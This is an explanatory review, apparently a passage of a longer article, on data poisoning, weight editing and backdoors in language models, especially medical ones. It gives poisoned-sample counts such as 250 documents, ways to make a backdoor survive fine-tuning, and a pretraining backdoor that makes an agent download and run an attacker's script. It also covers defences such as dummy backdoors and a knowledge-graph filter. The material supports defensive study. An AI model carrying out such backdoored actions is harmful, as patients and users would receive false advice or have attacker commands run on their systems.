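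Most of this evidence comes from small models. Han and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights and warn that their findings may not apply to larger ones. Chen and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Thede and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion. *MedMKEB* (2025) extends editing tests to models that also read images, including three medical ones. Among the models in the 2023 preprint, a larger model was no safer. Success with paraphrased prompts rose from 90.1% in a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights to 95.0% in GPT-J. The formula applies to a table of any size, but one layer may not have as much influence in a much larger model.

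### Tampered LoRA adapters

A rank-one edit has the same form as the product *BA* that a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds to *W*. In the small example above, *B* is the column (−1, 1) and *A* is the row (1, 0). For GPT-J, an attacker could store the edit as 20,480 numbers in a file of about 40 kilobytes and share it separately from the model.

A rank-one edit also leaves a recognizable pattern, because it adds multiples of the same row to every row of the table. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern can help an investigator find the edited layer. An attacker can avoid such a simple pattern by training a higher-rank adapter on harmful examples, as Yang and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments with vaccines and drug combinations. Such training may also suit an attacker who wants to plant many facts. In the cancer-treatment tests by Thede and colleagues,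 continued training, often with adapters, raised accuracy on new findings by an average of 49 percentage points, far more than MEMIT or AlphaEdit did.

Tampered adapters can spread through sharing, just as tampered models do. Aroua and colleagues describe an attack called CBA that plants a backdoor in a LoRA adapter without the original training data, so an attacker could alter someone else's popular adapter and upload it again.

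Developers can also combine adapters by adding their changes together:

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

The tampering can persist after this step. If the second adapter in the small example responds only to the key (0, 1), the key (1, 0) still produces the false value. Real adapters overlap more, so combining them may weaken or distort the planted behaviour.

An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained for, or a closely related one, so a tampered adapter can affect fewer systems than a tampered base model. But it is easier to overlook. A hospital might use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to confirm that its base model is genuine, then add a stranger's adapter without checking it.

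## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Weight editing needs no poisoned examples, but an attacker who can reach only the training data has to supply enough of them for the attack to work. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker needs more poisoned examples as the training set grows, and every clean document a developer adds gives some protection. But the same few hundred documents could work against both a small model and a very large one if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

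Earlier pre-training experiments usually poisoned a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They planted a backdoor in a corpus of that size with 250 documents. There is less evidence on planting false medical claims, which need no trigger, and some of it conflicts with this result.

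### 250 documents at every model size

The team pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. It usually used about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

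The backdoor was designed to make the model write harmless gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers tested the models on 300 openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

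The timing of the backdoor's appearance also tracked the number of poisoned documents a model had trained on. Halfway through training, every model had trained on about half of its poisoned documents, although the largest had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all of them, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents.

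The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. In a collection of 12 billion tokens, that is a poisoning rate of 0.0035%. The table shows how the rate falls in larger collections and how many documents an attacker would need to keep it constant.

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | 250 |
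| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 2 trillion tokens (LLaMA 2) | 0.00002% | about 42,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the team tested nothing beyond 260 billion tokens. Model size and corpus size grew together in the main experiment, and larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide a real effect of dilution. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text help separate the effects of model size and corpus size. The extra clean text made little difference, but these models cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

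### Other training runs need different numbers

The figure of 250 comes from one training set-up. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples.

Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each less effective. When every example in a step was poisoned, the backdoor needed about four steps of 1,024 examples, or more than 4,000 in total. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates to learn the behaviour. Four steps were enough whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training.

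The team also poisoned the fine-tuning of two chat models. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. The team fine-tuned the other model, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public service. The switch to German reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

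The researchers fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

Success rate = (2/*n*)^*k*, where *k* = *b*^*m*

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *m* is the number of poisoned ones, and *b* is a constant of about 0.9. Solving for *m* at a success rate of 80% gives:

*m* = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/*b*)

Dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The numerator is 3.33 for 1,000 examples and 3.88 for 100,000, while the denominator stays the same, so a dataset 100 times larger requires only about 17% more poisoned examples. The team warns that other equations could fit the same results, so this one describes only the tested range, not a general law.

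The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 examples, an attack needed 20 poisoned ones to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore face quite different risks if they trained at different learning rates.

These counts come from behaviours that are easy to learn. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is more serious, but it mostly draws out answers the model could already give, whereas one that makes it state a false drug interaction has to replace something the model has learned. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Even so, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security, restates the result as a finding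 about poisoning in general. The estimate of 100 to 500 samples for health care systems relies on similar reasoning.

### Competing evidence

A likely reason medical misinformation behaves differently is that it competes with accurate text. This is an inference from several studies, and nobody has tested it directly on a medical model.

Training lowers the loss by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in its data. Suppose that *F* texts complete a statement about a drug falsely and *T* texts complete it correctly. For that statement alone, the loss is lowest when the model gives the false version a probability of:

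*F* / (*F* + *T*)

An invented trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, so *T* is zero and the probability is 100%, however large the corpus. For a common drug with 1,000 false articles and 9,000 accurate ones, the probability is 10%. If the corpus grows tenfold and the number of accurate articles rises to 90,000, the same 1,000 false articles give a probability of only 1.1%, and the attacker needs 10,000 to get back to 10%.

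Real models do not follow this formula exactly, because they also generalise from related facts. But researchers can still test its predictions that accurate text about the drug will weaken the attack, that text on unrelated subjects will hardly matter, and that a rarely discussed drug will be easier to attack than a common one.

The fine-tuning results for Llama fit this account. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data to as many as 100,000 examples, but these were harmless questions, which don't show a model how to answer a harmful one. The dataset always included as many harmful requests with refusals as harmful requests with poisoned answers. Adding clean data therefore lowered the poisoned share of the whole dataset, but half of the examples with harmful requests still had poisoned answers.

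### The medical results

The lowest dose in the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, about 2,000 articles, increased harmful output by 4.8 percentage points. That is eight times as many documents as in the gibberish attack but only about 2.5 times as many tokens. The effect was also far weaker than a complete collapse into gibberish, as one would expect for a subject with so much accurate text. Because the experiment reduced the number and the share of false articles together, it cannot show which of the two matters. It also cannot establish the minimum dose, because every dose tested had an effect.

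Yang and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because replacing normal answers with harmful ones raised both the number and the share of poisoned samples. The normal answers covered the same kinds of questions as the harmful ones, which may help explain why some attacks kept getting stronger as the poisoned share rose to very high levels.

The fever experiment by Xie and colleagues gives the competing-evidence account mixed support. Both the number and the share of poisoned samples mattered. Correct examples about fever protected the model, as the account predicts, but so did correct examples on other medical subjects, which it does not predict. Medical subjects overlap, though, so a question about an infection may reinforce some of the same knowledge as a question about fever. The account also fits Jia and colleagues' finding that models' endorsement of health myths followed the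 balance of supporting and opposing text.

### General models and false facts

Tian and Rizoiu came closest to directly measuring how true and false statements compete in training data. In their main experiment, on capital cities, the training text for each target country contained 465 true statements. With 500 false statements added (52% of the total), two small Qwen models preferred the false capital for 55% of the countries. With 1,000 added (68%), they preferred it for every country. The models' preference switched at about the point where false statements began to outnumber true ones.

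In separate runs without any true statements about the target countries, 128 false statements per country were enough to reverse all 12 facts. This result also fits the account, but those runs used other models and a higher learning rate. In the runs with 500 and 1,000 false statements, false text made up between 21% and 35% of the training tokens, far more than is typical of web poisoning.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on true and false statements about 52 subjects. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

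Every run lasted 12,000 steps, so the final results again don't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share. But a full run with 10% false statements contains about as many of them as 1,200 steps of only false statements, so the two can be roughly compared. The fully poisoned runs had already shifted visibly towards the false answers after about 1,000 steps, which suggests that the true statements in the 10% run weakened the attack.

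Studies disagree about whether familiar facts are harder to change. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts that were accurate except for one altered detail, such as a founding date. They compared well-known subjects with obscure ones from the same field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. With 200 poisoned examples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known subjects and 53.6 for the obscure ones. Causing the same damage took about 40% fewer poisoned examples for obscure subjects.

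Churina and colleagues found the reverse, with larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. Different measurements may partly explain this. Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities of a true and a false answer, a measure that can drop further when the model starts with a strong preference for the true answer.

Peng and colleagues also diluted their poisoned examples with 49 or 99 times as much unrelated clean text. They report that their findings held, which supports the prediction that unrelated text offers little protection, although their charts show smaller effects after dilution.

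The brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues can be used to compare pre-trained models that received similar amounts of poison at different rates. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, which gives the approximate totals below. The last column shows how much more often the poisoned model favoured the planted company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model size (weights) | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift (percentage points) |
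|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

The first two models shifted by similar amounts despite a tenfold difference in poisoning rate, but the shifts in the last two differed more. At a constant rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, as poisoned tokens increased twentyfold. Their number therefore seems to matter even without a trigger.

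This is consistent with the competing-evidence account, because the clean models had almost no preference between the companies. Ordinary text may contain few direct comparisons of competing vaccines, such as Pfizer's and Moderna's. However, the models also differed in size, and the test used only 20 held-out statements for each pair of companies.

### An experiment that could settle the question

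Researchers could keep the number of false articles about one drug fixed and change the rest of the training text in two ways. One set of models would train on ten times as much unrelated text. Another would train on the original amount, with accurate articles about the drug replacing some of the unrelated text. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| What determines success | Ten times as much unrelated text | More accurate articles about the drug |
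|---|---|---|
| Number of false articles | No change | No change |
| Their share of all training text | Attack weakens | No change |
| Their share of text about the drug | No change | Attack weakens |

The experiment should cover a common drug and a rare one, with several training runs for each condition and a triggered backdoor for comparison. Tian and Rizoiu list part of this design, varying true statements and exposure separately, as future work. A fine-tuning version would cost far less than pre-training and would also test a defense hospitals could use. If the last row is correct, a hospital could make its model harder to poison by adding accurate examples about its most dangerous drugs, even before finding any false ones.

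## Why tampering survives later training

A hospital usually trains a downloaded model further before using it, but training on clean examples often fails to remove a backdoor. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to change how the model responds when the trigger appears. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models, because the main attempt to repair a poisoned medical model dealt with misinformation that needs no trigger.

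### Three attempts to repair a poisoned medical model

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three repairs that Alber and colleagues tried on models with 4 billion weights. Two of them changed only the prompts, not the weights. The first added an instruction to the start of every prompt to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. The second searched 23,474,386 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and added the closest match to the start of each prompt. The team tested both on the model trained with the smallest share of false text, 0.001%.

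For the third repair, the team fine-tuned a model with a poisoning rate of 0.1% using ten passes through MedQuAD, a collection of 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of the three repairs significantly reduced harmful output, but the trials were too small to rule out a useful effect. The supplement lists 30 prompts for the retrieval trial in one place and 20 completions in another, and the search returned only nine different abstracts. The original poisoning had raised harmful output by 4.8 percentage points, with a P value of about 0.04. If reviewers read a similar number of passages after the first two repairs, a repair that removed half of that increase would have had a P value of about 0.15 to 0.19, which the team would have counted as no significant reduction.

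Alber and colleagues caution that the lack of instruction training may also have weakened the first two repairs. A model trained only to continue text handles a request to avoid harm as more text to continue, and it has not been trained to base an answer on a retrieved abstract.

Only the fine-tuning trial tested whether later training removes the poison, and that training was fairly light. It used about 2,560 weight updates, compared with 100,000 in pre-training, and its learning rate was a quarter of the pre-training peak. The model had already trained on about 105 million tokens of false articles. The MedQuAD pairs would have to average about 640 tokens each to match that amount over ten passes, and they cover medicine broadly rather than focusing on the attacked subject. The result is a reason not to rely on general medical fine-tuning as a repair, but the trial did not test whether a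 larger set of correct examples about the attacked subject would work.

There is even less evidence on whether edited facts survive later training. Han and colleagues describe a test of persistence over time, but it took place entirely within a conversation. They planted a false fact at the start, asked unrelated questions, and then repeated the original prompt. All four models gave the false answer again. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so there was no reason to expect the edit to disappear. Han and colleagues also argue that an edit to a base model can carry over to versions that other people fine-tune from it, but the main article reports no experiment that fine-tuned an edited model.

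### Why clean examples leave a backdoor in place

A single feed-forward layer, with its key *k* and table of weights *W*, is enough to illustrate the mechanism. When the model makes an error on a training example, gradient descent changes the table as follows:

*W*new = *W* − *ηek*ᵀ

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *e* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It is large when the model's answer is badly wrong and close to zero when the answer is already good. If *t* is the key for an input that contains the trigger, the layer's output for that input becomes:

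*W*new*t* = *Wt* − *ηe*(*k*·*t*)

The last factor, *k*·*t*, measures how much the two keys overlap. Suppose the trigger's key is (1, 0) and the clean example's key is (0, 1). The overlap is zero, so the planted output doesn't change. If the clean key is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, and the planted output moves 60% as far as the output for the clean example.

Two things therefore protect a backdoor. The trigger gives its inputs unusual keys, and the attacker has already trained the model to answer clean inputs well, which keeps *e* small. Some overlap always remains in real models, however, because they have many layers and training also changes how they compute the keys.

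Tampering loses this protection when later training data covers the same inputs. With untriggered poisoning, a correct example about warfarin and ibuprofen has almost the same key as the poisoned examples. The model's answer to it is badly wrong, so training makes a large correction. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary word such as "fever" has a similar weakness, because many hospital notes mention fever alongside a correct diagnosis.

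Tampering can also fail to persist when later training moves the shared weights far enough. With a high learning rate or a long run, many small overlaps add up. Such training may also damage abilities that the hospital wants to keep.

Experiments on general-purpose models broadly fit this account. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained a model containing several backdoors on clean web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors still worked as well as before.

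Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted backdoors that made Llama-2 7B insult the user, then fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples. Afterward, the model still gave rude or aggressive replies to 80% to 95% of triggered instructions when the trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence or a particular grammatical structure. When the trigger was GPT-4o's writing style, fine-tuning cut that share from 83.5% to 1.8%. The clean examples came from an older OpenAI model, so their style may have been close enough to GPT-4o's to teach the model to respond normally to triggered instructions too.

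### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

The best-known early demonstration that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Fine-tuning requires access to a late stage of development, so the study did not test whether an outsider who can only publish web pages could plant a backdoor that survives everything a developer does afterwards.

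In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that turn a user's request into computer commands. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of the text, roughly 500,000 short documents. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

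The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from an employee of that company.

It also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts, such as manuals and notes on software changes, and stated the link between trigger and command as fact.

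All later training used clean data and had three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples taught the model to follow instructions and write commands.
- Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers taught it to favour the safer answer in each pair.
- Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks rewarded commands that worked.

Each agent attempted about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger, 32 times each. The main success rate is the share of requests for which the malicious command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. The table shows averages over three training runs for the file-path trigger and the documents that stated the link as a fact. The last column gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

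| Model size (weights) | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. Before this stage, the models had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, so they rarely acted on the backdoor they had already learned. The next two training stages had little effect on the backdoor.

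The 92.7% figure is relevant when an attacker needs only one success across many uses of an agent, so the single-attempt rate of 50.9% is more relevant to a doctor who asks a question once. The final rate also varied between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% in the middle-sized model.

Attacks were more successful on larger models. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the amount cannot explain the difference. The researchers expect models with more than 4 billion weights to be at least as vulnerable, but they did not test any.

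The rare-character trigger was much weaker, reaching 10.5% in the largest finished agent. Some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a fairly natural step. The rare characters appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the team had excluded requests to download or install anything.

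The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more. With the file-path trigger, imitation conversations produced a final success rate of 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response pattern but do not correct what the model learned as fact. This fits the overlap explanation, since later training consists of conversations, which bear little resemblance to statements in a technical manual.

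Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of 300 requests, and their command-writing scores were close to those of an unpoisoned agent. Unpoisoned agents never issued the command, even when the trigger was present.

The attack was much weaker with less poisoned data. With the rare-character trigger, a single run of the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005% ended with a 1.4% success rate, and every run with 250 poisoned documents ended at zero.

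In a model of 1.3 billion weights, by contrast, clean training removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted without a trigger. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one would expect this contrast if a trigger protects planted behaviour from later training.

The agent experiment's implications for medical advice are less clear. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and left open whether behaviour that varies with the situation would last as well. Their attack is more like advertising a particular clinic than recommending a false dose adjusted to each patient. A hospital's training data might also weaken a medical backdoor more than the clean data weakened theirs, because if the trigger is a drug name, the hospital's notes will probably contain that name alongside correct treatment.

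### Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (AAAI 2026) by choosing a trigger that clean training would reinforce.

One attack method compares the gradient from clean examples with the gradient from examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's output. It measures their agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The attacker then searches for trigger words that raise the similarity, because when the gradients agree, a training step that improves the model's ordinary answers also tends to strengthen the backdoor.

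The team gives an upper limit for the loss on triggered examples after fine-tuning, assuming that the model's ordinary performance does not get worse:

New backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (*β*/2)*Δ*² − *υΔG* cos *φ*

*Δ* is the largest distance that the weights may move, cos *φ* is the cosine similarity, and *β*, *υ* and *G* are positive constants. Greater similarity lowers the limit on how much the backdoor loss can rise. The team concludes that with perfect similarity the loss cannot rise, but this follows from the formula only if *Δ* is no greater than 2*υG*/*β*. If *Δ* is larger, the squared term dominates and the formula no longer guarantees that the backdoor survives.

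In the experiments, the backdoor made small general-purpose models refuse to judge whether a film review was positive when the review contained the trigger. Attack success was the share of triggered reviews that the models refused to judge. The team then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews. The table shows attack success before and after this fine-tuning for an ordinary trigger of rare words, a backdoor planted by weight editing, and the trigger designed to last.

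| Model | Ordinary trigger | Weight editing | Trigger designed to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% | 100% → 100% |

Clean training almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor in two of the three models. This kind of training was the most likely to remove a backdoor because the clean examples came from the same task as the triggered ones. In those two models, the edited backdoors worked only about half the time before clean training, but the training barely changed them. This is the closest available test of Han and colleagues' claim that edits survive fine-tuning, although it tested a trigger rather than a medical fact.

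The gradient measurements only partly explain these results. Cosine similarity was 0.60 for the optimised trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger whose success fell to 70%. A value of 0.20 is still weak agreement, so on this measure alone, clean training should have slightly strengthened the ordinary backdoor. The team measured gradients only at the model's last layer and may have missed conflicts elsewhere.

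Next, Cui and colleagues trained the models on computer code and school maths, mixing in some of the old film reviews so the models wouldn't forget the first task. The optimised trigger still worked 99% to 100% of the time. When the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without the old reviews, attack success dropped to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell from 94% to 81%. Restoring the reviews brought attack success back to 100% and accuracy to 88%. A hospital that repeats old examples to preserve a model's skills could therefore preserve a backdoor too.

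The conditions favoured the attacker, who built the trigger around the same task that the user later trained the model on. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and someone would still have to insert the trigger, a string of 3 to 15 tokens, into each input.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

A hospital usually does not know a backdoor's trigger, or even whether one exists, so it cannot target the backdoor by training the model on triggered inputs paired with correct answers. Three papers from 2026 use a known backdoor as a substitute, because removing it may also disrupt the unknown one.

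In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they chose, then fine-tuned the model on inputs containing that trigger, paired with proper answers. To see why this might affect another backdoor, they compared the model's internal activity with and without each trigger. Different triggers with the same purpose changed that activity in similar ways, especially in the middle and later layers. In those layers, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types.

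The main tests used backdoors that made a model obey harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 99 requests. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training on harmful requests and refusals, without any trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
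|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the method reduced the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. It also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion weights. General helpfulness scores held up in the Llama and Qwen models but fell in Mistral, for instance from 4.63 to 4.04 out of 10. Each result comes from a single run.

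The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the unknown backdoor made it obey harmful requests, removing the dummy hardly affected the unknown one.

Bouger and colleagues studied this transfer by planting eight backdoors in the same model. Some changed the language, tone or capitalisation of the output, and two made the model write a fixed sentence. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either capitalisation backdoor. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

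Two other models, from the Gaperon family, acquired their language backdoors during pre-training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing one language backdoor also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor that the team added later weakened both language backdoors. Removing a known backdoor planted after an attack can therefore weaken one planted at a much earlier stage of training.

Bouger and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when removing two backdoors required similar changes inside the model. However, all the triggers they planted consisted of three unusual words. They acknowledge that the model may have learned only to ignore such phrases, in which case the method might not work when the trigger is a drug name or a writing style.

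Defenders can use Kim and Lee's method without guessing the attacker's aim. Kim and Lee added four known triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words. An attacker's examples made up 20% of the same dataset. Kim and Lee then trained the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the known triggers, to prefer proper answers. The success rate of the insult backdoors fell to 0.9% or less in both Llama-2 7B and Qwen3-8B. After the defence, the share of ordinary instructions that Qwen3-8B answered properly was 1 to 6 percentage points lower.

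Kim and Lee's result conflicts with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that a dummy backdoor barely helps when its purpose differs from the attack's. Timing does not explain the conflict, because both teams planted the known triggers in the same training run as the attack. Kim and Lee used four known triggers instead of one and a training objective that directly penalises the planted responses, and either change might explain it. Until someone tests both methods on the same backdoors, it is safer to assume that the dummy should resemble the suspected attack.

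None of these three papers tested a medical model. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies when the attacker's aim is unknown, but an attacker in medicine could have many aims, such as promoting one clinic, hiding one drug interaction or discouraging one vaccine. It is unknown whether removing a dummy built for one aim would weaken attacks with other aims. A hospital would also have to teach its model dangerous advice on purpose, then make sure the advice was gone before any patient was affected.

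## Checking samples against a medical knowledge graph

Tampering is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so a hospital has good reason to look for poisoned samples before fine-tuning. One proposal is to compare every medical statement in the training file with a database of accepted facts. Alber and colleagues built such a check, and it caught 91.9% of harmful passages in their test. However, their scores imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, and they tested it on text that models had written, not on training data.

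A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triplet of a concept, a relation and a second concept. One example, from *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, is "hypertension, is treated with, ACE inhibitors". A graph lists what its makers recorded as true and rarely marks a statement as false. If a program doesn't find a claim in the graph, the claim may be wrong, or nobody may have recorded it.

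### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a passage claims that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, a stroke caused by bleeding. The claim is dangerous because aspirin makes bleeding worse. The check handles it in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts the triplet "aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke". Its instructions tell it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication" and links that the text does not clearly state.
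2. MedCPT, a small language model trained on PubMed searches, turns each part of the triplet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Terms with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program finds the concepts and the relation in the graph whose embeddings are closest. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the program ignores looser ones.
4. Language-processing software looks for a negation, such as "does not", in the relation.
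5. The program looks up the matched triplet, "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph does not contain it, so the program flags the claim.

The correct sentence "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" shows why the fourth step is necessary. Its relation also matches "may treat", because embeddings often place a phrase close to its opposite. Without the fourth step, the program would look up the same missing triplet and flag a true sentence. When it finds a negation, it reverses the result. If *h*, *r* and *t* are the matched concept, relation and second concept, and *G* is the set of triplets in the graph, the program accepts a claim when:

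(*h*, *r*, *t*) ∈ *G*, for a sentence without a negation

(*h*, *r*, *t*) ∉ *G*, for a sentence with one

The second rule treats a relation's absence from the graph as evidence that the relation is false. If the graph lacks a genuine use of a drug, the program flags text that states the use and accepts text that denies it. Some planted misinformation is a denial, such as the claim that antidepressants do not work. The program can catch this claim if the graph records what antidepressants treat, but it might miss a false denial about a new drug whose uses are not yet in the graph.

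The matching step can also turn a claim into its opposite. The supplement's list of relations includes "interacts with" and "contraindication", but none that means "is safe with". Given the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the program might choose "interacts with" as the closest relation, find that triplet in the graph and accept the claim.

### The false-positive rate behind the scores

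Alber and colleagues report three main scores for whole passages, and the supplement adds a fourth:

- Recall, the share of harmful passages that the check flags, was 91.9%.
- Precision, the share of flagged passages that are harmful, was 80.3%.
- F1, an average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 85.7%.
- Accuracy, the share of all passages that the check classifies correctly, was 78.1%.

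The supplement does not give the false-positive rate, the share of harmless passages that the check wrongly flags, but these scores are enough to calculate it. Let *p* be the harmful share of the test passages. The check misses 0.081*p*. It correctly flags 0.919*p*, and since these are 80.3% of everything it flags, it wrongly flags 0.919*p* × (1/0.803 − 1), or 0.2255*p*. The two kinds of error together make up 21.9% of all passages:

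0.081*p* + 0.2255*p* = 0.219

This gives *p* = 0.71, so about 71% of the passages were harmful and about 29% were harmless. The check wrongly flagged about 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones.

F1 is a poor measure of the check's performance here because so many of the test passages are harmful. Flagging every passage would give an F1 of about 83%, only slightly below the check's 85.7%.

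The supplement also has scores for a version labelled "Manual", which presumably used triplets extracted by people. By the same calculation, half the passages in that test were harmful and the check flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Both versions should have been tested on the same passages, so either the tests differed or one of the scores is wrong. The false-positive rate is uncertain, but even 22% is high for a filter.

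### Why the graph matters more than the look-up

The team used a graph called BIOS, built by software from papers and abstracts in PubMed. The full version has millions of concepts. After removing synonyms, the team kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They relied on the embeddings to match alternative names.

A simulated test shows how well the method works when the graph has no gaps. It used 100,000 triplets, some copied from the graph and others made false by shuffling their parts. The check was 99.4% accurate and flagged no true triplets, as expected, since they all came from the graph. The false triplets were also easy to catch, because the graph links fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible pairs of concepts. Shuffled triplets usually make no medical sense, whereas an attacker would choose more plausible ones.

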